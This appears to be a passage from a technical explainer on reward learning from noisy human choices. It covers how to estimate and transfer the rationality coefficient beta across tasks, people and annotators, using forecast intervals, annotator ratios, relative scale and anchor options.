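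Some domains are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also use two ratios. Normalized transfer error divides the transfer error by the lowest error any of the compared models achieves when fitted to the new domain. Transfer deterioration divides it by the same model's error after refitting in the new domain. A deterioration of 1 means that refitting would not reduce the error, while 3 means that the transferred model's error is three times what it would be after refitting.

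The spread of past errors gives a forecast interval, a range that should contain the error in the next domain. If there are n domains and the researcher fits the model in one at a time, the next transfer error is below the τ quantile of the past ones with a probability of at least

τ·(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, but it assumes that the next domain comes from the same population of domains as the earlier ones.

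Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of people from 14 papers. The task was to predict the sure amount people would value as much as a given lottery. They compared economic models with two black-box algorithms, which learn predictions from the data without a theory of choice. The economic models included cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. One algorithm was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

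When fitted and tested on the same group, the algorithms predicted slightly better than the two main economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than the random forest's. Prospect theory was more dependable when transferred between groups. The forecast interval for its normalized transfer error was 1.02 to 2.62, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Each interval had at least an 81% chance of containing the error in a new group.

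The advantage depended on what changed between groups. In data from 30 countries, where people valued almost exactly the same lotteries, the forecast intervals for transfer error were practically identical. The random forest did poorly mainly on new lotteries. Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An expected-utility model fitted to that answer predicts that the person will value a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10 at $10.80. A decision tree trained only on the first lottery predicts $3 for the second one too.

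This result is encouraging for the logit rule, which can also extrapolate to payoff gaps that weren't in the calibration. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that predicts very accurately in a single domain. But a prediction test can miss large errors in β. Andrews and colleagues note that their method also works for parameters if the error is defined as the difference between the estimates in two domains. For β, the natural choice is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates, because inferred rewards are wrong by the ratio of the assumed β to the true one.

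### Forecasting λ in a fifth game

The four matching pennies games show how uncertain such a forecast can be. Friedman's separate estimates of λ were 5.41, 0.76, 2.01 and 7.30. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve on a log scale, their natural logarithms have a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 1.03. The 95% range for the logarithm of λ in a fifth game is

1.02 ± 3.18 × 1.03 × √(1 + 1/4) = 1.02 ± 3.65.

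The middle of this range is a λ of 2.8, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.07 to over 100, a factor of about 40 each way. Much of this uncertainty comes from having only four games. Even if we knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, the 95% range would still extend a factor of 7.5 each way.

The guarantee from Andrews and colleagues doesn't assume a bell curve, but it is weak with only four games. The largest ratio between any two of the four estimates is 9.6. If we take λ from one of these games at random and use it in a fifth game from the same population, there is at least a 60% chance that it is off by a factor of 9.6 or less. To raise the guarantee to 95%, we would need 39 games.

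Both calculations treat the estimates as exact and the games as typical. Each λ has sampling error and is fitted as a single value for both players, so the true variation is probably smaller. But the games all have the same basic structure, and a target task could differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

The same calculation can help a researcher choose how to scale β, by comparing several scalings on known tasks and carrying over the one whose values vary least. For example, the row players' separate λ values give a 95% factor of about 25 each way, but multiplying each λ by the range of the row player's payoffs reduces the factor to about 5.5.

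The researcher can't check for any of these errors on the target task, because its rewards are unknown. The calibration tasks should therefore resemble the target and vary in the ways that the target might differ from them. Andrews and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases where some kinds of domain are more common in the future than in the past. With 39 tasks, the 95% guarantee falls to 88% if every kind of task is between half and twice as common as before. There is no guarantee if none of the calibration tasks are of the same kind as the target.

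### Carrying over a distribution

A system can carry over the whole distribution of β from the calibration tasks instead of a single value. With the distribution from the four games, an 80% choice rate implies a reward gap of about 0.5, with a 95% range from 0.013 to 19. The system would learn which option is better, but almost nothing about how much better. This is still more useful than a precise but wrong estimate, because a travel assistant could respond to the uncertainty by asking, before booking, how much the traveller is willing to pay.

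This approach assumes that the new task resembles the calibration tasks and that only β changes. It doesn't help when people use a different rule on the new task, such as comparing where two paths lead instead of the rewards along them.

β varies between people as well as tasks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* re-analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers knew the correct answers, and individual coefficients ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 per step of difference. The coefficient for the whole group was 1.14. A system that used it for everyone would infer gaps about 60% too small for the noisiest person and 2.4 times too large for the most precise one.

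*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* applies the same idea to consumer choices. It lets people differ both in their weights on individual features and in the overall scale of those weights, which would be smaller for someone who chose more randomly. But someone whose weights are all twice as large as another person's may be half as noisy or may care twice as much about every feature, so attributing differences in scale to noise requires an assumption.

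One could also skip the calibration and estimate β from the target choices. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the possible reward functions to do this. The estimate then depends on how large the system assumes those functions are. If all the candidates have length 1 but the real one has length 3, the estimated β will be about three times too high. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* makes this kind of assumption explicitly, by rescaling the rewards to a standard size after each round of fitting and adjusting the workers' coefficients to compensate.

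*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) estimates a person's utility function and the size of their errors together, using prior information about their attitude to risk to narrow down the function's shape. The size of the errors still has meaning only relative to the method's unit of utility.

### Letting β vary with the question

A system can also set β separately for each question, but it can't learn these values from the choices alone. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that if every pair of options has its own β, any reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair fits the choices perfectly. This is because a small reward gap with a high β can predict the same choices on a pair as a large gap with a low β. The system therefore needs outside information about how hard each question is.

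Zhu and colleagues' networks get this information from the payoff table, and Horter and colleagues get it from a language model that judges whether an answer shows a cognitive bias. If D is the judged probability of bias, their formula is

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))],

where θ is the cut-off and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes it. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, their model reached 82.7% accuracy. With five biased labels for every unbiased one it reached 53.5%, still above the 42.4% it scored before this training.

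These results depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most 1 point higher for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which the judge's answers were reversed. Their method assumes that people have a true preference which the bias hides.

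Because β depends on the answer as well as the question, the logit rule no longer gives consistent probabilities. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and β is 0.9 if the person picks A and 0.1 if they pick B. The rule then gives A a probability of 71% and B 48%, which add up to more than 100%. We therefore can't use this β to convert choice rates into reward gaps.

Response times could provide outside information without a judge. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good, and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while its response time revealed 0.035 bits. This is still very little, so a system would need many answers. It would also have to assume that response times depend on the gap in the same way on the target task. But people may, for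 example, take longer over a long text even if one answer is clearly better.

### Ratios between annotators

If several people judge the same options, we can compare their reliability without calibration. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, giving log odds of 1.39 and 0.41. If both value A over B by the same amount, that unknown amount cancels when we divide the log odds, and the first annotator's β is 3.4 times the second's. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) uses this to learn the rewards and the β ratios together.

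The method assumes that the annotators want the same things. If the second annotator likes B more than the first does, the system will treat that difference in taste as noise and give the second annotator's opinions less weight.

The ratios can also leave the direction of the rewards undetermined. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* allows negative coefficients for annotators who tend to pick the worse option. Flipping the sign of every reward and every coefficient then leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The starting values of the rewards determine which of the two versions the paper's method learns. A designer could instead assume that most annotators do better than chance, or include one annotator known to be reliable.

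If the researcher knows one annotator's β on the target task, the ratios between annotators' β values give everyone else's, so the calibrated coefficient has to transfer for only one person. An error in that person's β changes all the others by the same factor, which rescales the inferred rewards but leaves the annotators' relative weights correct.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows why a system might want to question its less reliable teachers. If a teacher always picks the better option, the system learns the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Occasional choices of the worse option also show that the gap is small. The paper proves that a system which knows each teacher's β will learn the true reward function if it asks enough random questions. If the assumed β values are all four times too high, the same procedure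 can settle on rewards a quarter of their true size, so the system needs to know how noisy a teacher is to measure gaps from their choices.

### Relative scale between sources of data

Researchers who study consumer and travel choices often combine surveys with records of real decisions. They expect choices to be more random in one source than in the other, so they estimate the ratio of the two sources' coefficients, called the relative scale.

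Suppose a survey gives fitted weights of 0.8 for comfort, 1.2 for speed and −0.4 for price, while real purchases give 0.4, 0.6 and −0.2. Each fitted weight is β times the true weight. The purchase weights are all half the survey weights, so the simplest explanation is that people have the same tastes in both settings but β is half as large for purchases. If the purchase weight on price were −0.6 instead, no single factor could explain the difference, and people would seem to care more about price when they really pay.

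To test this formally, the researcher compares a model that has separate weights for each source with one that has shared weights and a single relative scale. With three features, the first model has six parameters and the second has four. If the first model fits significantly better, the sources differ in more than scale.

This method can't connect a typical calibration task to its target task, because the values assigned to coloured tiles give no information about what someone wants from a household robot. The two tasks must share at least one feature that people value equally in both. Money may be suitable if people treat a payment for a token the same way as a payment for a meal.

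A researcher can also add options of known value to the target task. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two responses of known value, called anchors, are enough to determine the scale of the rewards and the noise in its model. If β is fixed, the researcher could estimate it on the target task from people's choices between two anchors with different known values. β would not have to transfer from a separate calibration task, but this method assumes that people choose between the anchors as carefully as between the other options. If the anchors are unusually easy to compare, the measured β will be too high for the rest of the task.
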